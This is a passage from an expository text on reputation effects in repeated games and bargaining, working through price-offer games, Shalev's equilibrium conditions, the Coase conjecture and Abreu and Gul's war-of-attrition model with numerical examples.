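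An example shows how much of her payoff the high type can lose. Suppose the buyer is the high type with probability 0.9 and the committed low type with probability 0.1. The seller asks 2 for eight periods and 1 in the ninth, then repeats the cycle. Both types refuse 2 and accept 1. If the high type ever accepts 2, or refuses 1 in the ninth period, she proves that she is not committed, and the seller asks 2 forever after.

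Why doesn't the seller ask 1 more often? If he asks 1 too early, the committed type accepts, as her rule requires, but the high type refuses. Her refusal reveals her type and starts a free phase, in which he asks 0 and she refuses every positive price, because he would ask 2 forever if she accepted one. The refusal is worth $2\delta_1$ to her. Accepting would earn her 1 today and, since he would take her for the committed type, 1 in every later period, so she refuses if $\delta_1$ is above 1/2. (If he offered a lower price, she would still refuse it as long as $\delta_1$ is at least 2/3.)

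If the seller asks 1 too early, he therefore earns 1 forever with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.1. If he keeps to the cycle, his expected payoff is lowest at the start of the eight bad periods, but at $\delta_2=0.99$ it is still about 0.107, so he keeps to it. The high type buys at 1 in one period out of nine, so her payoff is about 0.11, however patient she is.

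A less patient seller accepts only shorter cycles. The table gives the longest cycle he accepts when the committed type has probability 0.1, and the payoff that cycle gives a very patient high type.

| Seller's $\delta_2$ | Periods in the longest cycle | High type's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 0.11 |

The high type's guarantee is nearly 1 when $\delta_2$ is 0, but it can fall by half if the seller cares even a little about the future. If the committed type has probability 0.01, the cycle can be 69 periods long at $\delta_2=0.99$, and the high type's payoff falls to about 0.014.

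The seller also does badly in these equilibria, since he sells only once per cycle. He does much better if the high type sometimes reveals herself. Suppose he asks 2 in the first period, and the high type accepts with probability 5/6. If she accepts, she pays about 1.5 in every later period. If the buyer refuses, the probability of the committed type rises to $0.1/0.25=0.4$, and the seller then alternates between asking 2 and 1, with the same threat as before if he asks 1 too early. He keeps to this pattern because it is worth almost 0.5, while deviating is worth 0.4. The high type gets about 0.5 whether she accepts or refuses. When both players are very patient, the seller earns about $0.75\times1.5+0.25\times0.5=1.25$, which is more than the 1 he would get if the high type's reputation made him always ask 1.

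### Shalev's conditions

If the low type chooses freely, she is an ordinary player with her own payoffs, and her behaviour must also be part of the equilibrium. Shalev (1994), in *Non-Zero-Sum 2-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Known-Own Payoffs*, described all equilibrium payoffs in such games when neither player discounts and the uninformed player knows his own payoffs.

For each type $k$ of the informed player, let $\pi_k$ be the long-run frequencies of outcomes when she is that type. Let $A_k(\pi)$ be type $k$'s average payoff from frequencies $\pi$, and $B(\pi)$ the uninformed player's. Shalev's conditions are as follows.

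- **Uninformed player's individual rationality.** $B(\pi_k)$ is at least his minmax payoff for every type $k$ separately.
- **Informed player's individual rationality.** The uninformed player has a single strategy that can hold every type $k$ to at most $A_k(\pi_k)$ at once.
- **Truthful choice.** No type would prefer another type's outcomes, so $A_k(\pi_k)\ge A_k(\pi_j)$ for all $k$ and $j$.

The second condition requires a single strategy because the uninformed player doesn't know which type he is punishing. Equivalently, for any weights $q$ on the types, the weighted average of their payoffs must be at least the informed player's minmax payoff in a stage game where her payoff is the average of the types' payoffs with the same weights.

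Without discounting, a list of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome if and only if some frequencies satisfy all three conditions. In the corresponding equilibrium, the informed player reveals her type at the start.

The first theorem of Cripps and Thomas applies Shalev's conditions to discounted games. As the informed player's discount factor $\delta_1$ tends to 1, with the prior and the uninformed player's discount factor $\delta_2$ fixed, the informed player's payoffs in every Nash equilibrium come arbitrarily close to a list that meets these conditions.

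Two of the conditions hold for any discount factors. If truthful choice failed, one type would gain by copying another. If the informed player's payoffs were not individually rational, she could ignore her type and play one fixed mixed action forever, and at least one type would gain. The condition on the uninformed player depends on the difference in patience. If he expects less than his minmax payoff against type $k$, he must be predicting the next few periods wrongly for that type. Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 learning result limits how often this can happen, and the limit doesn't depend on $\delta_1$. When the informed player is patient enough, those periods have almost no weight in averages that use her discount factor.

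The 1996 bound uses the same reasoning for a committed type. With Shalev's conditions it is also possible to see what happens as a type becomes less rigid. In Cripps and Thomas's battle-of-the-sexes example, the other type earned 1 by playing her part in the normal type's favourite outcome, whatever her opponent did. Now let her earn $c$ instead when he goes along, where $c$ is from 1 to 2. For $c$ below 2, the conditions guarantee the normal type at least

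$$\frac{3(c+2)}{4(3c-2)} .$$

| Other type's payoff $c$ | Normal type's guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 |
| close to 2 | close to 0.75 |

When $c$ is 1, the other type can get her highest payoff on her own, so she never has a reason to give in, and the guarantee is the same as for a committed type. When $c$ is larger, she benefits from the uninformed player's cooperation, so he can reward her for sometimes giving in. This makes her behaviour less useful for the normal type to copy. When $c$ reaches 2, copying guarantees the normal type no more than her minmax payoff.

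### A strategic low type

To apply the conditions to the price-offer game, let $x_H$ and $x_L$ be the shares of periods in which the high and low types buy, and let $t_H$ and $t_L$ be their average payments per period, counting a period without a sale as 0. Their payoffs are

$$v_H=2x_H-t_H,\qquad v_L=x_L-t_L .$$

No price is negative, so the seller always gets at least his minmax payoff of 0 from each type. He can hold both types to 0 at once by asking 2 forever, so the buyer's individual rationality requires only that $v_H$ and $v_L$ are not negative. This leaves truthful choice. A high type who copies the low type gets $2x_L-t_L=v_L+x_L$, and $x_L$ is at least $v_L$ because payments are not negative. A low type who copies the high type gets $x_H-t_H=v_H-x_H$, which is at least $v_H-1$. Hence

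$$2v_L\;\le\;v_H\;\le\;v_L+1,\qquad v_L\ge0 .$$

These inequalities describe a triangle, and an equilibrium exists at each corner whenever $\delta_1$ is above 1/2, for any $\delta_2$. The seller's payoffs in the table assume that the low type has probability 0.1.

| What the seller asks | Who buys | High type's payoff | Low type's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | High type only | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
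| 1 | Both types | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Both types | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium in the first row is the one that gave the high type nothing when sellers were short-lived. It is still an equilibrium with a long-lived seller, because if he asks a price strictly between 0 and 2, the free phase starts and he never earns anything again. Similar threats support the other two equilibria. Both types refuse any price above 1 in the second and any price above 0 in the third.

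A public coin toss before play begins can produce any payoffs in between. In this game, Shalev's conditions therefore describe exactly which payoffs the two types of buyer can get. The high type can get anything from 0 to 2, the same range as when the seller knows her type. She always gets at least twice as much as the low type, but the low type may get 0, so this does not guarantee her a positive payoff.

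When the players are equally patient, the same inequalities limit what the seller can earn. With a low type of probability 0.1, they give

$$0.1\,t_L+0.9\,t_H\;\le\;1.8-0.8\,x_L-v_L .$$

The right-hand side is largest when the low type never buys, because every sale to her forces the seller to leave more surplus to the high type, who is nine times as likely. The maximum of 1.8 is what he would earn if he could commit to a price of 2, so the equilibrium in the first row gives him the monopoly profit.

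A seller who can't commit to a price would normally be tempted to lower it after a refusal, so the high type would refuse in order to get the lower price. Here he can't gain by lowering it, because both types would still refuse. The buyer's threat to refuse lower prices therefore has the same effect as a binding promise by the seller to keep the price high. It benefits him and hurts the high type, even though she helps to carry it out.

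### When the conditions are only necessary

In general, the theorem excludes some payoffs when the informed player is much more patient, but it doesn't show that all the others can occur. Pei notes that if the uninformed player's discount factor stays below 1, some payoffs that meet the conditions may be unattainable however patient the informed player is.

In the product-choice game, for example, suppose the customer knows that the firm is normal. With only one type, Shalev's conditions require only that each player gets at least the minmax payoff, so they allow the firm to earn anything up to 8/3. But to earn more than 2, the firm must sometimes sell the customised product while certain to shirk, and the customer accepts this only if later periods compensate him. He loses 1 today and can gain at most 2 in each later period, so the firm can't earn more than 2 if his discount factor is below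 1/3.

Cripps and Thomas also prove a partial converse. If all the inequalities hold strictly and both players are patient enough, an equilibrium exists with payoffs arbitrarily close to the chosen ones. This holds however much more patient one player is than the other.

When the players are equally patient, the conditions may not be necessary. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski 2008) describes the equilibrium payoffs for two types and equally patient players, assuming that the possible payoffs are varied enough. These include all the payoffs that are possible without discounting, and typically others. One reason is that the uninformed player needs to get his minmax payoff only on average over the types he still considers possible. He may do badly against one of them for a long time, and when the players are equally patient, that time has a significant effect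 on their payoffs. This is why the normal type's payoff in the battle of the sexes could fall below 2.25 when the players were equally patient.

This difference doesn't matter for the buyer in the price-offer game. The seller can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 against either type, so the inequalities for $v_H$ and $v_L$ hold at all discount factors.

### A smallest bid

Schmidt gives an example of repeated bargaining in which the informed buyer does have a useful guarantee. In every period, a seller with no costs and a buyer who values the good at 1 simultaneously submit bids from $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two bids.

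If the buyer always bids $1/n$, the seller's only best reply is to bid $1/n$ too, which earns him $1/n$. This is also his minmax payoff, because the buyer has no lower bid and so can't stop him from selling at $1/n$. The game therefore has conflicting interests, and Schmidt's theorem applies. If the buyer may be committed to the lowest bid, a sufficiently patient normal buyer gets nearly $(n-1)/n$ in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types are possible. The seller gets about $1/n$ in most periods.

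The example depends on the smallest bid being positive. Schmidt points out that a buyer who could bid 0 would hold the seller to a payoff of 0, leaving him indifferent between all his bids. The seller might then ask for more than 0, and there would be no trade. Schmidt concludes that bargaining over a fixed surplus is not quite a game of conflicting interests, since the players need some cooperation to trade at all.

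The effect of the smallest bid also appears in the number of periods in which the seller can hold out. If he asks for more than $1/n$ from a buyer who bids $1/n$, he loses only $1/n$, but he may hope for a price of up to 1 later. With the direct calculation used for the chain-store game, the number of such periods is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\mu^*)}{\ln\left(1+\frac{1-\delta_2}{n-1}\right)} .$$

The table uses a prior of 0.1 on the committed buyer and $\delta_2=0.9$.

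| Smallest bid | Most periods of holding out | Buyer's floor at $\delta_1=0.9999$ | Buyer's floor at $\delta_1=0.99999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 208 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2,280 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

A smaller bid raises the commitment payoff but slows learning, so only a very patient buyer benefits. As the smallest bid approaches 0, the number of periods grows without limit.

Introducing a smallest price would not help the buyer in the price-offer game, because she can refuse any price and the seller's minmax payoff stays at 0. In the auction, she can bid low but can't prevent a sale to a seller who accepts the lowest bid.

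### A known last period

Ending the game at a known date also restores the guarantee, even when the low type is strategic. In the last period, the low type accepts any price below 1, so the seller never asks less than 1 and the low type earns nothing, whatever she did before. One period earlier, refusing a price below 1 can't bring her any later reward, so she accepts it. The same reasoning applies to all earlier periods, so a strategic low type follows the committed type's rule.

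Now suppose the seller wants to learn the buyer's type for certain when $n$ periods remain, and both players have the discount factor $\delta$. A high type who accepts reveals herself and pays 2 in every later period. If she refuses instead, he takes her for the low type and asks 1 from then on, which is worth $\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^{n-1}$ to her. To persuade her to accept now, he must leave her at least this much, so he can ask no more than

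$$2-(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^{n-1}) .$$

If the sum is above 1, this price is below 1. The low type would then accept it too, and the seller would learn nothing. In a very long game the sum is close to $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is above 1 exactly when $\delta$ is above 1/2.

Partial learning is still possible, because the high type can randomise. Solving the game backwards at $\delta=0.9$ shows that when $n \ge 2$ periods remain, the seller asks 1 if the probability of the low type is above $1/2^{n-1}$. With a prior of 0.1, he asks 1 until four periods are left. He then tests the buyer with prices of about 1.27, 1.19 and 1.10, and asks 1 in the last period if she has refused them all. If she accepts any of them, he asks 2 for the rest of the game. Each of these test prices makes the high type indifferent between buying now and waiting to buy at 1 in the last period. As she refuses them,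 the seller's belief in the low type rises from 0.1 to 0.25, then to 0.5 and then to 1.

The number of test periods grows slowly as the low type becomes rarer. It is at most 7 for a prior of 0.01 and at most 10 for a prior of 0.001. The next table shows how the length of the game affects the average payoffs when the prior is 0.1 and both discount factors are 0.9.

| Periods in the game | Seller's average payoff | High type's average payoff |
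|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The seller's average payoff falls from 1.8 towards 1 as the relationship gets longer. The high type then has more to gain from hiding her valuation, and the seller sells at the low valuation nearly all the time. If he could commit to a price of 2 in every period, he would earn an average of 1.8 however long the relationship lasted.

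### The rental model

These calculations are an instance of the rental model in Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), which studies a long relationship between a seller and a buyer with a private valuation. When the seller rents the good period by period and can't commit to future prices, he charges the low valuation until close to the end.

Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. Liang, in lecture notes also titled *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, explains that a seller who learns the buyer's valuation early will take her whole surplus in later periods, so she reveals very little early on. When the high type is likely enough for a monopolist to serve only her, Liang ranks the seller's profits as highest if he can commit, lower if he sells the good outright without commitment, and lowest if he rents it without commitment.

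The ranking assumes that the seller can recognise the buyer. Liang notes that renting without commitment earns the full commitment profit if buyers are anonymous. In the price-offer game with a prior of 0.1, that profit would again be 1.8. A high type has no reason to refuse a price of 2 if the seller can't link her refusal to the buyer he meets next period. Her gain from hiding her valuation, and most of the seller's loss, therefore depend on a record of her past decisions.

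Hart and Tirole also let the parties sign a long-term contract that they can later renegotiate. According to Liang, such contracts raise the seller's rental profit to what he would earn by selling without commitment, which is still below the full commitment profit.

### Schmidt's finite bargaining game

*Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* reverses the roles by making the seller the informed player, since only he knows his costs. A buyer makes an offer in each of a finite number of periods. The seller can have any number of possible types, none of which is committed to a fixed strategy.

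The seller with the highest possible costs takes the place of the low type in the price-offer game. Schmidt proves that, in sequential equilibria with a weak Markov property (a restriction on how strategies may depend on past play), this seller accepts an offer if and only if it covers his costs. Sellers with lower costs copy him. The buyer tests them only near the end of the game, and a limited number of times. Until then, the seller can credibly refuse any price below the highest possible costs.

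Unlike Schmidt's theorem for conflicting interests, the result doesn't need a patient informed player. The seller may be much less patient than the buyer. Schmidt (1990), in *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Model*, stated that the result was independent of both players' discount factors, but the version published in 1993 requires the seller's discount factor to be above 1/2.

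The price-offer game with a last period behaves the same way. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 and the seller doesn't discount, he still asks a price of 1 until only four periods are left. His patience makes him value information more, but the price at which the high type is willing to reveal herself depends on her discount factor, not his.

The same game suggests why the informed player's discount factor must be above 1/2. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.4 and the game is very long. The high type is then willing to reveal herself at prices that the low type refuses. If the prior probability of the low type is 0.1, the seller opens at about 1.73, and the high type accepts with probability 8/9. A refusal raises the probability of the low type to 0.5. The seller then asks about 1.33, which the high type accepts with certainty. The seller therefore learns the buyer's type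 within two periods and earns about 1.55 on average, well above 1. The high type gets only about 0.16.

Schmidt's theorem for conflicting interests allows types of any kind. The finite bargaining game allows only types that differ in their costs, and Schmidt says this is why its result does not need conflicting interests. In the price-offer game, adding a type that punishes the seller for asking 1 could keep him from doing so, as the indifferent type did in Schmidt's counterexample.

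The result for the uninformed side is much the same in all the finite models. In Schmidt's game, the buyer pays a price equal to the highest possible cost until near the end, even if that cost is unlikely. In the rental version of the price-offer game, the seller earns little more than 1 per period in a long relationship, although the buyer values the good at 2 with probability 0.9. In the infinite game with a strategic low type, the seller can earn anything from 0 to 1.8. A known last period therefore rules out both the seller's best and worst equilibria.

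The seller may also be able to learn the buyer's valuation at lower cost if he can offer more than a single price. Beccuti and Möller (2018), in *Dynamic adverse selection with a patient seller*, study a seller who is more patient than the buyer and can commit only for the short term. When he rents, his best mechanism lets her choose between a contract with certain delivery and one with only some probability of delivery, which lowers the cost of learning her valuation. He learns more by renting than by selling.

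## A single sale, and reputations on both sides

Suppose now that the buyer wants only one unit and the game ends when she buys it. The reputation bounds rely on a long future in which the informed player collects her commitment payoff, which outweighs a limited number of bad periods. This buyer has no such future, because her reputation is worthless once she has bought. It can only get her a lower price, and she has to delay the purchase to get it, which shrinks the value of the deal for both sides. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a buyer who values the good at 2 and waits ten years to pay 1 does no better than one who pays 1.39 today.

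But if the game ends with the sale, players have no later periods in which to reward or punish each other. In the price-offer game, a strategic low type refused a price of 0.5 because sellers would reward her with free units. With only one unit for sale, nobody can offer her that reward.

### One good and a series of offers

A seller with no costs names a price in each period until the buyer accepts. The buyer values the good at 2 with probability 0.9 and at 1 with probability 0.1, and either type is free to accept or refuse any price. Both players discount by a factor $\delta$ per period, so a sale at price $p$ after $t$ refusals is worth $\delta^t p$ to the seller and $\delta^t(v-p)$ to a buyer with valuation $v$.

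The seller never asks less than 1. Suppose the lowest price he would ever ask were some $m$ below 1. Both types would then accept a price slightly above $m$ at once, because waiting would delay the trade without bringing a price below $m$. He would do better to ask that price than $m$, so $m$ can't be the lowest price he asks.

If the high type expects a price of 1 in the next period, she accepts anything up to $2-\delta$ today. If she expects $2-\delta$, she accepts anything up to $2-\delta^2$, and so on. By backward induction, the seller asks 1 immediately if the low type has probability at least 1/2. If the low type has probability 0.1 and $\delta=0.99$, he asks about 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and then 1. The high type randomises at the first two prices and accepts the third for certain. Each time the buyer refuses, the seller's belief that she is the low type rises, in the same steps as in the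 repeated game with a known last period.

The seller earns about 1.016, compared with 1.8 if he could commit to a price of 2. The high type gets $\delta^3$, or about 0.97. This equals the lower bound on her payoff against short-lived sellers when the low type was committed and both types accepted a price of 1. In this case, the low type is strategic and the seller is as patient as the buyer.

In *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information* (1985), Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole studied this case, in which the lowest valuation exceeds the seller's cost. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that the equilibrium is unique for almost all distributions of valuations, and that all sales occur within a finite time. The opening price tends to the lowest valuation as $\delta$ tends to 1. This result is the Coase conjecture,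 named after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good competes with his own future price cuts.

### When the lowest valuation equals the cost

Backward induction needs a last price at which everyone buys. If valuations go down to the seller's cost, there is no such price, because he gains nothing by selling at cost.

Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium that Sobel and Takahashi found in 1983, the seller's price is always the same fraction of the highest valuation he still considers possible. At $\delta=0.99$ he opens at 0.091, and only buyers with valuations above 0.91 accept. He then lowers the price by about 9% after every refusal. His expected profit is about 0.045, compared with 0.25 if he could commit to the monopoly price of 0.5. At $\delta=0.9999$ his expected profit falls to about 0.005.

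Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson generalised this result in *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (1986), but only for stationary equilibria, in which a buyer's response to a new lowest price does not depend on earlier prices. Prices collapse because the seller gains by speeding up. If he makes offers very frequently, there must be some period in which hardly anyone buys. He could skip that period's price and charge the next one immediately, which brings all later sales forward. The few buyers who would have bought at the skipped price now pay slightly less, but he loses far less on them than he gains from the earlier sales, unless his remaining profit is already close to zero.

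The argument assumes that the prices buyers accept don't depend on how fast the seller lowers his price. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, dropped this assumption and proved that, as the time between offers shrinks to zero, any profit from zero to the monopoly level can arise in equilibrium. In the example, the seller might open near 0.5 and lower the price very slowly. If he ever cuts it faster, buyers expect the price to collapse, and he earns only the low profit of the stationary equilibrium. Once only buyers with valuations below 0.5 remain, that profit is about 0.023 at $\delta=0.99$, so even very slow sales are worth more to him. The uninformed seller is therefore protecting a reputation, although he has no private type.

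Wolitzky compares the Coase conjecture with Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 theorem. In both, a patient informed player does almost as well as if her opponent knew her to be the type she would most like to copy. Unlike the 1989 theorem, the Coase conjecture holds even against a long-lived opponent, but it requires stationary strategies when the lowest valuation equals the cost.

The conjecture is also sensitive to whether the buyer has an outside option. If she can leave and take one with positive value, the seller asks the monopoly price in the only equilibrium, and buyers who refuse it leave. Nobody waits for a lower price, because the seller would never go below the lowest valuation among those who waited, and the buyer with that valuation would do better to leave immediately.

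If the seller's cost is private too, low prices can prevent trade. In *Durable Goods Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel and Deneckere (1992) proved that if the lowest-cost seller's opening price approaches her cost, the probability of trade tends to zero. That seller would then earn almost nothing and would copy any higher-cost seller who managed to sell, so higher-cost sellers can't sell.

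### One player who may be obstinate

These models keep the analysis simple by letting only the uninformed player make offers. If a player with a private valuation makes offers, each offer is also a signal. Her opponent can then deter almost any offer by treating it as proof that she is the weakest type, which leads to a great many equilibria.

*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys a different approach, in which players are uncertain about each other's obstinacy instead of each other's valuations. An obstinate type is a commitment type that always demands a fixed share of the surplus and accepts nothing less. Opponents can't deter it from making this demand, so whenever they face the demand, they have to consider that it may come from an obstinate type.

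Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook treats the case in which only player 1 may be obstinate. Suppose her obstinate type demands 0.6 of a surplus of 1. If the players can make offers frequently, player 2 gives her almost 0.6 with almost no delay, whatever the prior and whichever player is more patient.

The proof begins like the 1989 one. Player 2 refuses 0.4 only if he thinks player 1 may soon settle for less, and each time she doesn't, his belief that she is the obstinate type rises. He must therefore give in by some date $T$. Shortly before $T$, he has little to gain by holding out, because player 1 could get 0.6 by waiting a little longer and so won't settle for much less. If the two are equally patient, player 2 holds out until only a fifth of the remaining time is left only if he expects her to give way in the meantime with probability at least about 1/4. If she doesn't, his belief in the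 obstinate type rises by at least a third. Starting from a prior of 0.01, this can happen at most 16 times, because the belief can't exceed 1. But if the delay stayed above some fixed length however frequent the offers, the remaining time could be cut to a fifth more than 16 times. The delay must therefore shrink to zero as offers become more frequent.

In a repeated game, an equally patient opponent can hold out longer the more patient he is, because he fears punishment or hopes for a reward. Abreu and Gul (2000) explain in *Bargaining and Reputation* that bargaining leaves no opportunity for punishment. Once both players have shown that they are not obstinate, only one equilibrium remains, and either player can end the game by accepting the other's offer.

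### The war of attrition

Abreu and Gul let either player be obstinate. A player who changes her demand reveals that she is not obstinate, and by Myerson's result she then gets about as much as if she had accepted her opponent's demand. Bargaining therefore reduces to a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other to concede. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds for any rules about who makes offers, as long as both players can make them often.

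Let player $i$ demand the share $\alpha_i$, with $\alpha_1+\alpha_2>1$. Let $r_i$ be her discount rate and $z_i$ the prior probability that she is obstinate. If she concedes, she gets $1-\alpha_j$, where $j$ is her opponent. Waiting costs her interest on that share, at the rate $r_i(1-\alpha_j)$. If player $j$ concedes, she gains $\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1$. She is willing both to wait and to concede only if player $j$ concedes at the rate

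$$\lambda_j=\frac{r_i(1-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1}.$$

Each player's concession rate therefore depends on the other's impatience. Obstinate players never concede, so the belief that a player is obstinate grows at her concession rate until it reaches 1 and concessions stop.

Both beliefs must reach 1 at the same time. If player 1 became certain first that player 2 was obstinate, she would concede at once. Player 2 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, which contradicts the constant rate. Player $i$'s reputation would take time $T_i=\ln(1/z_i)/\lambda_i$ to reach 1. The player with the longer time must concede at the start with some probability. If she doesn't concede then, her reputation jumps by just enough for both reputations to reach 1 together.

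Suppose both players demand 0.6 and are obstinate with probability 0.01. Player 1 discounts at 0.05 a year and player 2 at 0.10.

1. The concession rates are $\lambda_1=0.10\times0.4/0.2=0.2$ and $\lambda_2=0.05\times0.4/0.2=0.1$.
2. Player 1's reputation would take about 23 years to grow from 0.01 to 1, and player 2's about 46 years.
3. To reach 1 after 23 years, player 2's reputation has to start at 0.1. Not conceding raises it from 0.01 to 0.1 if he concedes at the start with probability 0.9.
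4. Player 1 expects $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=0.58$ if she is not obstinate. Player 2 expects 0.40, the same as if he conceded at once.

Together they lose 0.02 of the surplus to delay. If they were equally patient, neither would concede at the start, each would expect 0.40, and together they would lose 0.20.

### Relative patience and relative priors

Fudenberg and Levine's lower bound on the informed player's payoff rises towards the commitment payoff as that player becomes more patient. In the war of attrition, by contrast, halving both discount rates leaves both players' payoffs unchanged, because the contest can last twice as long but each year of delay discounts payoffs at half the rate. Payoffs depend on how patient each player is compared with the other, and on how likely each is to be obstinate. Both demands are 0.6 throughout the table.

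| Discount rates (players 1 and 2) | Priors (players 1 and 2) | Who may concede at the start | Probability | Payoffs (players 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.1 and 0.1 | Player 2 | 0.68 | 0.54 and 0.40 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.01 and 0.01 | Player 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 and 0.40 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.0001 and 0.0001 | Player 2 | 0.99 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.01 and 0.001 | Player 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 and 0.40 |
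| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.0001 and 0.01 | Nobody | 0 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.00001 and 0.01 | Player 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 and 0.58 |

If player 1's discount rate is 0.05 and player 2's is 0.10, player 1 loses her advantage only if the prior probability that she is obstinate is no larger than the square of the prior probability that he is, because his belief in her obstinacy grows twice as fast as hers in his. If his prior is 0.01, hers must be 0.0001 or less. If both priors shrink in proportion, the more patient player's advantage grows, because the contest lasts longer and the faster growth rate eventually outweighs any fixed ratio of priors.

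An extreme demand weakens the player who makes it. If player 1 demanded 0.7 against 0.6 in the main example, she would expect about 0.64. If she demanded 0.8, her reputation would grow no faster than player 2's and she would expect only 0.40. (This assumes that the prior attached to each demand is 0.01.)

Abreu and Gul allow many obstinate types with different demands, and each player chooses which to copy. As the priors shrink to zero in proportion, player $i$ can secure the largest available demand that is no more than

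$$\frac{r_j}{r_i+r_j}.$$

If all demands are possible, the players therefore divide the surplus in these proportions, 2/3 and 1/3 in the example. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which players without private types take turns making offers, has the same solution when offers are frequent. A player in Rubinstein's model gains by making offers more often than the opponent, but Abreu and Gul's division doesn't depend on how often each player makes offers.

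The result closest to the old one is Abreu and Gul's limit for unequal patience. As player 1 becomes infinitely more patient than player 2, she secures at least her greediest possible demand multiplied by the probability that he is not obstinate. For comparable patience, Fanning and Wolitzky describe a lower bound on a player's payoff that assumes a rational opponent but not equilibrium. A player who can announce a demand and is then committed to it with probability $z$ can guarantee herself $1/(1-\ln z)$, which is about 0.18 for $z=0.01$ and 0.13 for $z=0.001$. To get this, she must raise her demand at the rate of interest to compensate for delay.

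### Evidence

In *Bargaining and reputation* (2015), Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory, with computer players that stuck to a fixed demand. Subjects copied that demand more often when they might be facing a computer player. Fanning and Wolitzky add that many subjects still asked for an equal split, and that agreement took longer than the theory predicts.

Field data fit the theory less well. Wolitzky notes that the parties in union contracts and online sales often compromise, while in a war of attrition one side concedes completely. The theory predicts sudden concessions without haggling, because a player who changes a demand reveals that they are not obstinate.

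### Outside options and ultimatums

Players who can walk away may have no reason to build reputations. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Compte and Jehiel. Suppose each of two equally patient players may be an obstinate type who insists on 0.6, and each can leave for an option worth 0.45. A player who believed the opponent was obstinate would leave rather than accept 0.4. Building a reputation for obstinacy would therefore only drive the opponent away, so the players immediately agree on an equal split, as they would without obstinate types. The result applies only if obstinate types demand so much that the opponent would rather leave than accept. A player facing a demand of 0.52 would accept 0.48.

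Being able to issue an ultimatum can also hurt a player. In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) let player 1 take the dispute to court. A justified player, who takes the place of the obstinate type, goes to court as soon as she has evidence, but an unjustified player can bluff. A player who hasn't gone to court looks less likely to be justified, which slows the growth of her reputation.

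When justified types are rare and all demands are possible, player 1 gets the payoff from Abreu and Gul's formula, except that the rate at which evidence arrives replaces her discount rate if the evidence rate is higher. In the example, her share falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if evidence arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year. If both players can go to court and evidence arrives quickly for both, there may be many equilibria. In some, neither reputation ever reaches 1, and the dispute may go on forever however rare justified types are.

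### Repeated games with contracts

Two players in a repeated game can also end it by signing a binding contract. In Abreu and Pearce (2007), players choose actions in every period while they offer each other contracts for all future play. Each player may be one of many committed types, which truthfully announce their plans at the start. As committed types become rare, the players' payoffs converge to a single outcome, that of Nash bargaining with threats. In that model, each player chooses how to behave until they agree, and they then share the gains from agreement according to John Nash's bargaining solution.

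This is a much sharper prediction than the folk theorem for equally patient players without contracts. However, Wolitzky (2011) shows in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* that this prediction depends on the announcements. In Wolitzky's example, the players face a prisoner's dilemma where both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A tough type defects and demands 1 until its demand is met. If it is the only committed type, every normal player gets 1.

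Now add a soft type that behaves like the tough type but sometimes accepts a much worse offer. Normal players can prove at the start that they are normal, so anyone who doesn't must be soft or tough. Suppose the tough type accounts for a share $1/K$ of the committed types, and the soft types concede just often enough that an opponent who demands 2 gets it at a rate equal to the discount rate $r$. Waiting is then worth

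$$\frac{2r}{r+r}=1,$$

which is the same as accepting the demand for 1. The opponent is therefore willing to wait until only the tough type could be left, which takes $\ln K/r$ years. By then, discounting has reduced the value of 1 to $1/K$.

A normal player who copies the tough type thus gets at most $1/K$. Any division that gives both normal players more than this can be an equilibrium. If $K=10$, each can get anything from 0.1 to 1.9. The wait grows from 46 years at a discount rate of 5% to 230 years at 1%, so patience doesn't help. Unlike the 1989 floor, this floor depends on how common the tough type is relative to the soft one.

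A war of attrition can also arise in repeated games without contracts. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, study equally patient players who move in turn and may both be committed. Once one player reveals that he is normal, their one-sided guarantee for such games almost fixes later payoffs, as in bargaining. In their version of the battle of the sexes, both players get 0 while they hold out. Once one gives in, he gets 1 per period and the other gets 2. Each side must concede at a rate equal to the discount rate, so if each is committed with prior probability 0.01, the contest can last 92 years at a 5% annual rate.

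### Choosing to be obstinate

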